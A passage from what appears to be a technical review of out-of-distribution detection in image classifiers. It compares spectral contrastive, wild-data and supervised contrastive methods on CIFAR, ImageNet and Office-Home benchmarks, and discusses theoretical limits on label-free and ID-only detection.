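| House numbers | 28.92 | 0.86 | 2.11 | 10.86 | 0.13 |
| LSUN, cropped | 28.08 | 2.33 | 1.80 | 10.23 | 1.76 |
| LSUN, resized | 29.75 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Textures | 39.50 | 16.42 | 39.10 | 37.15 | 12.05 |
| Places365 | 42.67 | 23.89 | 30.48 | 37.56 | 40.97 |
| Mean FPR95 | 33.78 | 8.75 | 14.82 | 19.33 | 10.99 |
| Accuracy, noisy images | 75.05 | 31.08 | 69.23 | 84.07 | 84.06 |
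| Accuracy, clean images | 94.84 | 92.29 | 94.85 | 94.38 | 92.81 |

The spectral method accepts far fewer new-class images than SCONE on average (a lower FPR95) and classifies noisy images equally well, but it is about 1.6 points less accurate on clean images. Most of the improvement in FPR95 comes from the Textures dataset, where the spectral method is about four points less accurate than SCONE on noisy images.

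Energy training has an even lower mean FPR95 than the spectral method, but it misclassifies more than two-thirds of noisy images. This makes it unsuitable for a system that must also recognise known objects under changed conditions, though a developer who expects no such changes could reasonably prefer it. Its lower mean FPR95 comes entirely from Places365. On the other four datasets, its mean is 4.97%, compared with 3.50% for the spectral method. The two methods have nearly the same mean AUROC, at about 97.9% and 98.0%.

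On Places365, the spectral method accepts 41% of unfamiliar images, even though it trained on other images from the same collection. All four of the other methods that train on wild data do better, including ordinary outlier exposure, which accepts 27.02%. The energy score of a classifier trained without wild data is also slightly better, at 40.14%. Photographs of places may share skies, roads and fields with CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cars and animals. These shared features would give them the links to ID data that the panda lacks, but nobody has measured this.

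The methods that saw no wild data used a classifier trained on labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the spectral method had labels for only 25,000. This puts the spectral method at a disadvantage in the comparison and could explain some of its lower accuracy on clean images.

None of these measures counts how often the detector rejects noisy pictures of known objects. FPR95 compares clean ID images with new classes, and accuracy uses the classifier's answer whether or not the detector would have rejected the image. A system could score well on both and still reject many of the shifted images it is supposed to handle. Wang and Li plot the k-NN distances for one case, with house numbers as the new classes, and the noisy images lie close to the clean ones. A rejection rate for noisy images would be more useful than the plot, because detectors are known to mistake a change of style for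 a new class.

### Larger images and other styles

On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the new classes are plants from the iNaturalist collection and the covariate shift is again Gaussian noise:

| | WOODS | SCONE | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 10.50 | 27.13 | 21.00 |
| AUROC | 98.22 | 95.66 | 96.52 |
| Accuracy, noisy images | 44.46 | 65.34 | 72.58 |
| Accuracy, clean images | 86.49 | 87.64 | 86.68 |

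WOODS is the best detector here, with half the FPR95 of the spectral method. The spectral method has the best accuracy on noisy images, by seven points. It started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so this experiment doesn't show how well the spectral loss works when training from scratch at this scale.

Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, is a harder test of whether a detector recognises new classes. Wang and Li use 25 of its 65 classes in one style as labelled ID data. The wild data is all in another style and includes both known and new classes. A detector can't succeed by rejecting every image in the unfamiliar style, because some of those images show known classes.

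Averaged over the 12 combinations of styles, the spectral method accepted 12.0% of new-class images and classified 63.9% of the known ones correctly. ANNA, a method designed for this kind of task, accepted 23.3% and classified 65.6% correctly. The spectral method accepted fewer new-class images than ANNA in all 12 combinations. A third method, DAOD, was 69.6% accurate but accepted almost half of the new-class images. These results are better evidence for the spectral method than the near-perfect scores on house numbers, which almost every method trained on wild data can match.

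### What each ingredient contributes

Wang and Li compare the full method with two simpler spectral losses trained on the same images. One uses no labels and treats all the images alike. The other is NSCL, the novel class discovery loss from *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?*. These are the averages over the five OOD datasets, in per cent:

| Training | Copies of one image linked | Label edges | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, clean |
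|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, no labels | All images | No | 48.2 | 90.3 | 68.5 | 85.6 |
| NSCL | Wild images only | Yes | 22.4 | 95.5 | 78.3 | 90.1 |
| Full method | All images | Yes | 11.0 | 98.0 | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary classifier, k-NN | No wild data | No | 33.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 | 94.8 |

Spectral training without labels did worse than an ordinary classifier that had never seen wild data. On cropped LSUN, it accepted 81.3% of unfamiliar images as familiar, even though images from that dataset made up a tenth of the wild data used in training. This doesn't match the five-image example, where the panda is separated from the other images with or without labels. Real new-class images evidently don't form an isolated part of the graph that the network can separate without labels.

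The full method differs from the label-free loss only in its label edges, so the label edges account for a drop of 37 points in FPR95 and a gain of almost 16 points in accuracy on noisy images. These effects are much larger than the theory would suggest. In the five-image example, labels change which features the network learns only in a narrow range, and they don't change the panda's scaled distance. The improvements more likely come from linking different images of the same class, which the example leaves out.

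Results for different label weights point the same way. With textures as the new classes and $\phi_u = 1$, Wang and Li obtained:

| $\phi_l$ | Label edges as a share of total weight | FPR95 | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17% | 46.01 | 60.60 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 21.50 | 74.58 |
| 0.50 | 83% | 12.05 | 81.40 |
| 1.00 | 91% | 14.00 | 65.58 |

Detection improves greatly as the label edges get stronger, then levels off. At the highest weight, accuracy on noisy images drops by 16 points. Label edges join only labelled images, which are all clean, so weighting them very heavily may leave too little of the loss to connect noisy images with clean ones. With $\phi_u = 2$, however, accuracy on noisy images was highest at $\phi_l = 1$, so the drop may depend on the balance between the two weights or be due to chance.

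A developer can choose good weights without labelled OOD images. Wang and Li picked the weights that gave the best accuracy on a validation set of ID images, and for textures these weights also gave the lowest FPR95.

Unlike NSCL, the full method uses a loss that also links copies of the same labelled image. This barely changes FPR95 on house numbers (0.15% for NSCL and 0.13% for the full method), but reduces it from 39.04% to 12.05% on textures. One possible reason is that labels alone encourage the network to ignore differences within a class, while links between copies of one image preserve some of them. Another is that the full method treats labelled and wild images in the same way, which could make it easier to place both in one feature space. Wang and Li favour an explanation of this second kind.

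The effect of wild data is harder to isolate because every spectral variant trained on it. The closest comparison is with a labelled spectral network that Du and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone. That network had a k-NN AUROC of 92.89% on textures, compared with 98.25% here, and an FPR95 of 36.32% on cropped LSUN, compared with 1.76% here. Wild data is probably the main reason for gaps this large, but the two studies also used different networks, training lengths and numbers of labels.

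How much fine-tuning contributes is unknown. Wang and Li describe the variants as differing only in the spectral stage, so all presumably went through the same 20 epochs of cross-entropy training. If so, even the "label-free" network was trained on labels before the test. Measuring the k-NN score before and after fine-tuning would show whether the spectral features themselves separate new classes, which is what the theory describes.

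### Unfamiliar inputs of a familiar kind

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the test images come from the same datasets as the wild data but never appear in it. For house numbers, Wang and Li train on images from the official training set and test on the official test set. For datasets without an official split, they use 70% of the images for wild training and validation data and the remaining 30% for testing. They also use the same type of noise in training and testing.

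The network that detects house numbers has therefore already trained on thousands of unlabelled ones. This is a fair model of a deployed system that keeps meeting the same kinds of unfamiliar input. It provides little evidence about how well the network would detect a kind of input it has never met, which a detector trained only on ID data has to do. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* uses the term "stationary" for the setting where the unfamiliar inputs in training and testing are of the same kind, and its main comparison with other methods also uses this setting.

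The difference could be large. Du and colleagues' linear probes detected house numbers almost perfectly after training on other house numbers, but poorly after training on random images. A k-NN score doesn't draw a boundary around particular outliers as a probe does, so the drop might be smaller for Wang and Li's method. They could have measured the drop with their existing networks, by taking the one whose wild data contained house numbers and testing it on textures or places.

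Researchers have also built all of these mixtures from existing datasets instead of collecting them from a system in use. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on photographs of plant diseases, builds its mixture for WOODS the same way, by combining unlabelled plant images with images from ImageNet-O, a collection of unrelated photographs. It describes unlabelled data of unknown origin as the most realistic assumption among the methods it compares, and notes that the ratio of ID to OOD images in the mixture affects performance. In a real stream of plant photographs, most unfamiliar images would probably be other plants or unknown diseases, which are much closer to the ID data than anything in ImageNet-O.

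## How other contrastive and supervised features compare

Several well-known contrastive detectors train only on ID data, without the unfamiliar images that wild-data methods need. They use InfoNCE or its supervised version instead of the spectral loss. Their results are only an indirect benchmark for a spectral detector, because Du and colleagues compare the spectral loss with and without labels but not with other losses, and none of the studies below tests the spectral loss.

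### Rotated copies as negatives

SimCLR learns worse features for classification if it treats a rotated image as a positive partner of the original. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) instead rotates each training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the rotated images as negatives. The network therefore learns to separate each image from slightly unnatural versions of itself, which stand in for OOD inputs. *CSI* also trains an extra classifier to identify the rotation.

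To test these changes, Tack and colleagues treated one CIFAR-10 class as ID and the other nine as OOD, then averaged over the ten choices of class. Plain SimCLR had an AUROC of 87.9%. Using rotated images as positives lowered it to 76.5%, while the full CSI method raised it to 94.3%. About half of that gain comes from CSI's more elaborate score, which combines length and cosine similarity for all four orientations of an image and adds the rotation classifier's outputs. With only the length and similarity of a single copy of the image, the same networks reached 91.3%.

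CSI's training did not improve classification. When CSI and SimCLR were trained without labels on all of CIFAR-10, a linear probe reached 90.19% accuracy on CSI's features and 90.48% on SimCLR's. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to detection, so the good accuracy HaoChen and colleagues got with the spectral loss doesn't show that it would detect out-of-distribution inputs better than SimCLR.

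CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR on a texture dataset, where a rotated image still looks like an ordinary texture. Adding noise instead of rotating worked better.

With class labels, Tack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways and scored every network by its maximum softmax probability. Using one network type and one score makes it easier to see the effect of training. The table gives AUROC in per cent:

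| Training | House numbers | LSUN, corrected | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.6 | 87.5 | 85.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 97.3 | 91.6 | 88.6 |
| CSI with labels | 96.5 | 92.1 | 90.5 |

Supervised contrastive training beat cross-entropy on all seven OOD datasets in this test. But on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, it did worse than cross-entropy on five of eight OOD datasets. On photographs of birds, for example, its AUROC was 86.3%, compared with 88.0% for cross-entropy. CSI did best on all eight, though each figure comes from a single run.

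"Corrected" in the table refers to a flaw in the widely used resized version of LSUN. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artefacts that make the images easy to detect. When they resized the images properly, the AUROC of CSI without labels fell from 97.5% to 90.3%. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels also helped Du and colleagues' k-NN detector most on resized LSUN. If they used the flawed version, part of that gain may come from detecting the artefacts.

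### A single mean without labels

In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) keep SimCLR's training and change only the score. They scale the features to length 1 and compute a Mahalanobis score with one mean and one covariance matrix for all the ID data, so they need no labels.

A single mean works well on real features, although it fails in the ideal two-breed example. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, a ResNet-50 trained for 500 epochs reached an AUROC of 90.6% on CIFAR-100 and 99.6% on house numbers. Dividing the last layer's features into several clusters, each with its own mean, made detection worse.

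Sehwag and colleagues also measured how well each principal direction of the features separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The directions in which ID features vary most separated the two datasets least. Those directions dominate Euclidean distance but not the Mahalanobis score. Unlike the two-dimensional cat example, a real network has hundreds of directions in which an unfamiliar image can differ from ID images.

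The choice of score could matter for spectral features. Apart from the constant first coordinate, the ideal features vary most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so a k-NN score gives those eigenvectors the most weight. Du and colleagues tested their image features with linear probes and k-NN but not with a Mahalanobis score, so their k-NN results may understate how well the features can detect out-of-distribution data.

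Sehwag and colleagues compared SimCLR features with an ordinary classifier, using the same training budget and type of score for both. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC was 69.6% for the SimCLR features and 55.3% for the classifier. This is weak evidence that labels hurt near OOD detection, because the score puts the classifier at a disadvantage. On the same pair of datasets, they list an AUROC of 78.0% for a classifier scored by its softmax probabilities.

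SSD+, the version of SSD that uses labels, is trained with the supervised contrastive loss. On this pair it reaches 72.1% with the Mahalanobis score. The 78.3% in the main comparison comes from the softmax probabilities of a small classifier trained on the features, so that result is barely better than the older softmax baseline.

The label-free features contain more information about CIFAR-10 than the Mahalanobis score uses. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the detector five images from each OOD class, AUROC rose from 69.6% to 78.3% with the same features.

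Temperature has a large effect too. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 89.5% at a temperature of 0.5 to 85.5% at 0.1 and 71.6% at 0.01. The spectral loss has no temperature, but it pushes away a negative with a dot product of 0.9 nine times as hard as one with a dot product of 0.1, as InfoNCE does at a temperature of about 0.36. That temperature lies between the two that worked best for SSD, although similar pushes on one pair of negatives don't guarantee similar features.

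### Nearest neighbours on supervised contrastive features

Sun and colleagues applied their k-NN score to features learned with the supervised contrastive loss. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over five far OOD datasets was 97.93%, compared with 94.55% for features learned with cross-entropy. Both networks were ResNet-18s, but the contrastive one trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy one for 100, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

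The same pattern appears on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, average FPR95 over four OOD datasets fell from 54.68% with cross-entropy to 38.47% with the supervised contrastive loss. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 59.77% to 30.18%, but on textures it rose from 10.90% to 15.55%. The detector needs only a small part of the training set at test time, since average FPR95 was 39.18% with 1% of the training features.

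Other choices matter as much as the loss. Without scaling the features to length 1, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations in a trained network, lowered FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45%. A vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet with cross-entropy averaged 38.0% on the same four types of image, almost the same as the ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training. A spectral detector tested on a new architecture could therefore look better or worse for reasons unrelated to its loss.

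### Moving the classes apart

The supervised contrastive loss pulls images of one class together, but it doesn't directly control the angles between classes. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, add such control in a method called CIDER. Each class $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, a running average of its features scaled to length 1. For $N$ images and $C$ classes, CIDER minimises $L_{\mathrm{dis}} + 2L_{\mathrm{comp}}$, where

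$$L_{\mathrm{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{z_i \cdot \mu_c/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} e^{\mu_c \cdot \mu_{c'}/\tau}\right).$$

The compactness loss, $L_{\mathrm{comp}}$, pulls each image towards its class's prototype, while the dispersion loss, $L_{\mathrm{dis}}$, pushes the prototypes apart. Ming and colleagues expect OOD inputs to lie between the classes, where wider angles between prototypes leave more room for them.

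On CIFAR-10, the average angle between class prototypes was 67.2 degrees with cross-entropy, 75.5 with the supervised contrastive loss and 87.5 with CIDER. Ming and colleagues also measured how much farther OOD images lie from their nearest prototype than ID images do. This margin grew from 29.9 degrees with the supervised contrastive loss to 42.5 with CIDER. But detection hardly changed, with an average AUROC of 97.26% for CIDER, 97.22% for supervised contrastive features with k-NN and 97.38% for SSD+. A larger average margin doesn't help much if most of the increase comes from OOD images that were already easy to detect.

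CIDER helped more on CIFAR-100. With the same k-NN score, its features reached an average AUROC of 87.67% and an FPR95 of 46.89%, compared with 86.14% and 60.22% for supervised contrastive features. Removing the dispersion loss lowered CIDER's average AUROC to 85.67%. That loss raised AUROC from 85.75% to 96.33% on LSUN but lowered it from 79.63% to 73.43% on photographs of places.

Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculate the arrangement of prototypes before training the network. For $C$ classes, the sum of squared distances between prototypes is largest when every pair satisfies

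$$\mu_c \cdot \mu_{c'} = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

They move the prototypes to this arrangement, fix them there, and then train the network with a loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness loss. Because the prototypes no longer change, an epoch on CIFAR-100 takes about 50 seconds, compared with 131 seconds for CIDER.

A fully supervised spectral loss would produce almost the same angles. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, setting the constant $s$ to 1 gives exactly this arrangement. Setting $s$ to 0 gives right angles, which are very close to it when there are 100 classes, because the widest possible angle is then 90.6 degrees. In the ideal case, spectral training with labels could therefore space the classes this widely without an added dispersion loss. Du and colleagues' loss also keeps the edges between copies of one image, so its ideal features need not have these angles.

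With CIFAR-100 as ID data and a k-NN score, Zou and colleagues report an FPR95 of 43.52%, compared with 48.89% for their own run of CIDER. The difference in average AUROC was much smaller, at 87.82% compared with 87.39%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because CIDER's FPR95 was 46.89% in Ming and colleagues' main test and had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three runs.

The "provable" part of the method also needs an assumption about OOD inputs. Zou and colleagues state that the share of OOD inputs accepted is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between classes. This can't hold for every kind of OOD input. If every Scottish Fold had the same feature as a Ragdoll, moving the Sphynxes further away wouldn't help a detector reject the Scottish Folds.

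### Instance-level and class-level training

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) compared contrastive training with and without labels in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*. They trained ResNet-50s for 300 epochs with cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss or MoCo, which applies InfoNCE to negatives stored from earlier batches. They didn't train with the spectral loss, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

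The researchers used a Mahalanobis score with a separate mean and covariance for each class. These are some of the AUROC values, in per cent, averaged over eight runs:

| ID data | OOD data | Cross-entropy | MoCo | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
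| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 85.8 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 93.1 | 98.8 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 65.6 | 39.8 | 62.5 |

Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that label-free training suits far OOD detection but not near OOD detection. The first two rows support the claim about near OOD, but the results for far OOD are less consistent. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, MoCo did worse than chance at detecting handwritten digits, even though they look nothing like photographs of objects.

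The definition of near and far OOD is also uncertain. The dataset pairs were sorted by how often three classifiers confused OOD images with each ID class, using a cut-off chosen by hand. The pair of CIFAR-10 and house numbers falls on both sides of the cut-off, depending on the class, yet the discussion treats it as far OOD.

MoCo's performance depended heavily on the score used. Keshtmand and colleagues also tried kernel density estimation, which measures how densely training features surround an input and uses no labels. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, switching to this score lowered MoCo's AUROC on house numbers from 90.8% to 57.4%, but raised that of cross-entropy from 89.1% to 95.0%.

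Label-free contrastive training can do better at near OOD detection than MoCo's results suggest. SSD reached 90.6% on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network and no labels, while MoCo reached 78.4% even when its score used labels. SSD used longer training, a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.07, and features from before the projection network instead of its output. Temperature tests by Sehwag and colleagues suggest that temperature alone could account for several points of the difference.

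Keshtmand and colleagues offer another explanation. They modelled the features of each class, and of the whole training set, as normal distributions and measured how much these distributions differed. On CIFAR-10, the total difference was 44 for MoCo features and 194 for supervised contrastive features. MoCo features therefore capture more of what the classes have in common, which a near OOD image is likely to share.

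### How quickly the singular values decay

The Bristol researchers also measured how many directions the training features use. The singular values of the feature matrix give the strength of each direction. After dividing them by their sum to get $s_1, \ldots, s_D$, Keshtmand and colleagues calculate

$$\rho = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D} \log \frac{1/D}{s_i}.$$

The spectral decay $\rho$ is zero if all directions are equally strong and grows when a few directions dominate. Despite its name, it has no special connection to the spectral contrastive loss and can describe features from any network.

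For ideal spectral features, the graph determines $\rho$, because the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the retained eigenvalues. In the four-dimensional cat example, the eigenvalues 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 give a $\rho$ of 0.04. Adding label edges with half the total weight raises $\rho$ to 0.10.

Labels had a similar effect in the real networks. MoCo had the lowest $\rho$ on all five ID datasets, so its features used the most directions. Supervised contrastive features had a lower $\rho$ than cross-entropy features on every dataset except CIFAR-100. Where their $\rho$ was lower, they also had a higher AUROC with the Mahalanobis score on every OOD dataset.

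Keshtmand and colleagues take this as evidence that using many directions helps detection. But MoCo used even more directions and did worst on near OOD. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, supervised contrastive features beat cross-entropy on three of five OOD datasets despite their higher $\rho$. Extra directions help only if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones along them and the score weights those differences enough. Kernel density estimation doesn't rescale the directions, which may be why it worked so badly with MoCo.

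### Setting spectral features beside the rivals

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Du and colleagues' k-NN detector has an average AUROC of 94.2% over five far OOD datasets when its features are learned with labels and 86.5% when they are learned without them. The other studies use four of the same datasets but replace resized LSUN with iSUN, another collection of scenes, so the table also gives averages over the four shared datasets. All the networks are ResNet-18s. The CIDER figures are averages over three runs, apparently with its default k-NN score.

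| Features | Labels | Epochs | AUROC, five sets | AUROC, shared sets | FPR95, shared sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | No | 200 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 48.3 |
| Spectral | Yes | 200 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 39.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 100 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 30.3 |
| Supervised contrastive | Yes | 500 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 8.8 |
| CIDER | Yes | 500 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 11.7 |

Spectral features with labels roughly match cross-entropy on AUROC but have a clearly worse FPR95. Supervised contrastive features do much better on both measures. They also do better on near OOD data. Their FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 38.83% in Sun and colleagues' test, compared with 53.22% for spectral features with labels.

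Training length could explain part of this gap. In HaoChen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, probe accuracy kept rising between 200 and 800 epochs, but Du and colleagues trained for only 200. The studies also differ in batch size, augmentation and number of neighbours. Even nominally identical methods give different results. On CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive features with k-NN had an average FPR95 of 11.07% in Sun and colleagues' test and 13.66% in Ming and colleagues'. Differences of that size are far too small to account for the 30-point gap in FPR95 on the shared datasets.

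On CIFAR-100, the gap is smaller. Labelled spectral features average 84.4% AUROC over the five far datasets, against 86.1% for supervised contrastive features and 87.7% for CIDER. The other two methods again trained for 500 epochs and used a larger network, ResNet-34. The spectral detector did better on photographs of places, with 85.3% against 77.6% for supervised contrastive features and 73.4% for CIDER.

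The closest label-free comparison is SSD's ResNet-18 test, which reached an AUROC of 89.5% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Spectral features reached 82.0% with the same type of network and batch size. SSD trained for 500 epochs and used a Mahalanobis score, so the gap may not be due to the loss. Ordinary label-free contrastive features range from 57.6% to 90.6% AUROC on this pair of datasets, depending on the method and score.

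These results give no reason to expect the spectral loss to detect unfamiliar images better than the supervised contrastive loss. A fair test would train the same network with each loss, using the same positive pairs, augmentations and number of epochs, and would tune the spectral loss's length cap as carefully as the supervised loss's temperature. It should apply both k-NN and Mahalanobis scores to features from before and after the projection network, since the choice of score alone changed MoCo's AUROC by more than 30 points.

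## When features learned without labels miss unfamiliar inputs

A better loss cannot help a detector if the training pairs capture the wrong kind of similarity. Without labels, two images count as similar when cropping and recolouring could produce both from one photograph. A user who wants to reject unknown breeds needs images to count as similar when they show the same breed. If the paired images share a background more often than a breed, the leading eigenvectors describe the background, and the detector does not flag a new breed in a familiar place.

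### A new breed on familiar grass

Take four equally common kinds of cropped copy: a Ragdoll on grass, a Sphynx on grass, a Ragdoll on a sofa and a Sphynx on a sofa. Many crops contain a lot of scenery and only a patch of fur. Suppose the two copies in a positive pair show the same background with probability 0.9 and the same apparent breed with probability 0.7, independently. The first row of the normalised adjacency matrix is then (0.63, 0.27, 0.07, 0.03), and the eigenvalues are:

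| What the eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Grass from sofa | 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Ragdolls from Sphynxes | 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 |
| Ragdoll on grass and Sphynx on sofa from the other two | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |

Two-dimensional features put both cats on grass at (1, 0.894) and both cats on the sofa at (1, −0.894). The out-of-sample formula also places a Scottish Fold on grass at (1, 0.894) if it resembles the two known breeds equally, with a share of 0.45 for each cat on grass and 0.05 for each cat on the sofa. No score based on these features can then separate it from the known cats on grass. A Ragdoll in snow, tied equally to both backgrounds, lands at (1, 0), which is 0.894 from the nearest known cat. A k-NN detector would therefore accept the Scottish Fold, whose breed is unknown, and reject the Ragdoll, whose breed is known.

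A third dimension records breed, with a value of 0.632 for Ragdolls and −0.632 for Sphynxes. The Scottish Fold is now 0.632 from the nearest known cat, but the Ragdoll in snow is still 0.894 away, so the detector ranks the two in the wrong order. Real photographs have more than two backgrounds. With 200 equally common backgrounds, 199 eigenvectors for background would come before any for breed, so a 128-dimensional feature would leave breed out.

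Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, prove a related result for the spectral loss with a linear network. They model an image as a class feature, a subclass feature, one irrelevant feature such as grass or forest, and noise. Many networks reach the minimum loss, so they study the one with the smallest weights, since gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions. That network can lose class-relevant features if it has too few output dimensions or, even with enough, if augmentation preserves the irrelevant features better than the class-relevant ones.

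### The label-blindness theorem

In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell give a condition under which detection without labels must fail. They split the input $x$ into two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which could be background and breed. The training task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. Training looks for a feature $z$ that keeps everything useful for the task and as little else as possible, by minimising

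$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Their Theorem 3.1 states that any $z$ that minimises this loss and suffices for the task has $I(x_2; z) = 0$.

Choosing different ID classes doesn't help. If the class depends only on $x_2$, restricting the training set to Ragdolls and Sphynxes leaves the mix of backgrounds unchanged. The features still contain no information about breed, so a detector that has to recognise new breeds can do no better than chance. Yang, Yu and Desell call this strict label blindness.

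They use Fano's inequality for milder cases. It limits how accurate any prediction can be when the features contain little information about the answer. For example, suppose there are four equally likely breeds and the features carry 0.1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the breed. Any classifier using those features must then be wrong at least 58% of the time, compared with 75% for guessing.

The theorem depends on the assumption that training discards everything the task doesn't need. Real networks may keep much more, and few properties of a photograph are completely independent of each other.

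### Unfamiliar classes from the same dataset

Common benchmarks can miss this failure because their OOD images come from a different dataset and often differ in many ways besides class. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore built a benchmark called Adjacent OOD. They hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes, train on the rest and test whether the detector flags images from the held-out classes. They repeat this for three random splits. The datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 types of car and 101 dishes. In the facial expression dataset, a held-out expression may appear on a face seen in training.

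The table gives AUROC in per cent. The rotation method trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and the diffusion method scores how well a generative model restores hidden parts of an image. The researchers used CLIPN, a model pretrained on captioned images, without further training.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with labels, softmax | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
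| SimCLR, k-NN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, k-NN | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, better of two scores | 55.3 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

On faces and cars, the methods without labels or captions are close to chance. The classifier trained with labels does better, but its FPR95 still ranges from 81% to 89%. CLIPN does well on cars and food, whose names appear in its pretraining captions alongside similar pictures. It does poorly on facial expressions, where a caption containing "angry" may accompany a picture of a fist.

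SimCLR with k-NN separated the face dataset from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.7%, so its features are useful for far OOD detection. It also does better when the hidden classes look less alike. With hidden CIFAR-10 classes, however, its AUROC was 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the classifier trained with labels.

These results fit label blindness but don't establish it as the cause. Yang, Yu and Desell did not measure how much class information the features contained. They trained on 64-by-64-pixel images, and the car dataset has only 8,144 training photographs, so SimCLR may have learned poor features. The methods being compared also differ in both training and score.

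### Does the argument cover the spectral loss?

None of the methods in the benchmark used a spectral loss, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to one. Ideal spectral features are not minimal in the theorem's sense, because they keep as many eigenvectors as fit in $k$ dimensions. In the example with two backgrounds, three-dimensional features encode breed even though background links the images more strongly than breed does.

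In spectral contrastive learning, this failure occurs when the eigenvectors that distinguish the classes come after the $k$-th. Adding dimensions can fix this unless augmentation changes the class-relevant property at random. If two augmented copies of one photograph showed the same breed only half the time, the breed eigenvalue would be zero, and adding dimensions would not recover the breed. Nobody knows the order of the eigenvectors for real photographs, and a network's inductive bias can also change which ones it learns.

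### What ID data alone can teach

Even when features keep every detail, ID data don't show where OOD inputs will lie. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* without assuming a particular kind of feature. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ID data, approaches the lowest error that any detector in a chosen class can reach. The same rate must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

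Let $\alpha$ be the share of OOD inputs at test time, and let $R^{\mathrm{in}}(h)$ and $R^{\mathrm{out}}(h)$ be the errors of detector $h$ on ID and OOD inputs. When $\alpha$ is unknown, learnability requires

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R^{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\mathrm{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\mathrm{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1. In other words, detectors in the class must be able to do nearly as well as possible on both kinds of input at once.

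This condition fails when ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose the ID inputs are half type A and half type B, while the OOD inputs are half type B and half type C. Accepting everything gives no error on ID inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But with $\alpha = 0.5$, every detector gets at least a quarter of all inputs wrong, because it must treat all type B inputs the same way. Whether to accept type B depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be determined from ID data.

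Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over all possible distributions. Even when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the class of detectors has three ordinary properties: it has a finite VC dimension, it can reject any given input, and there is no limit on how many inputs its detectors accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and it is finite for most neural networks. With any finite training set, a region without examples could contain either unseen ID inputs or OOD ones.

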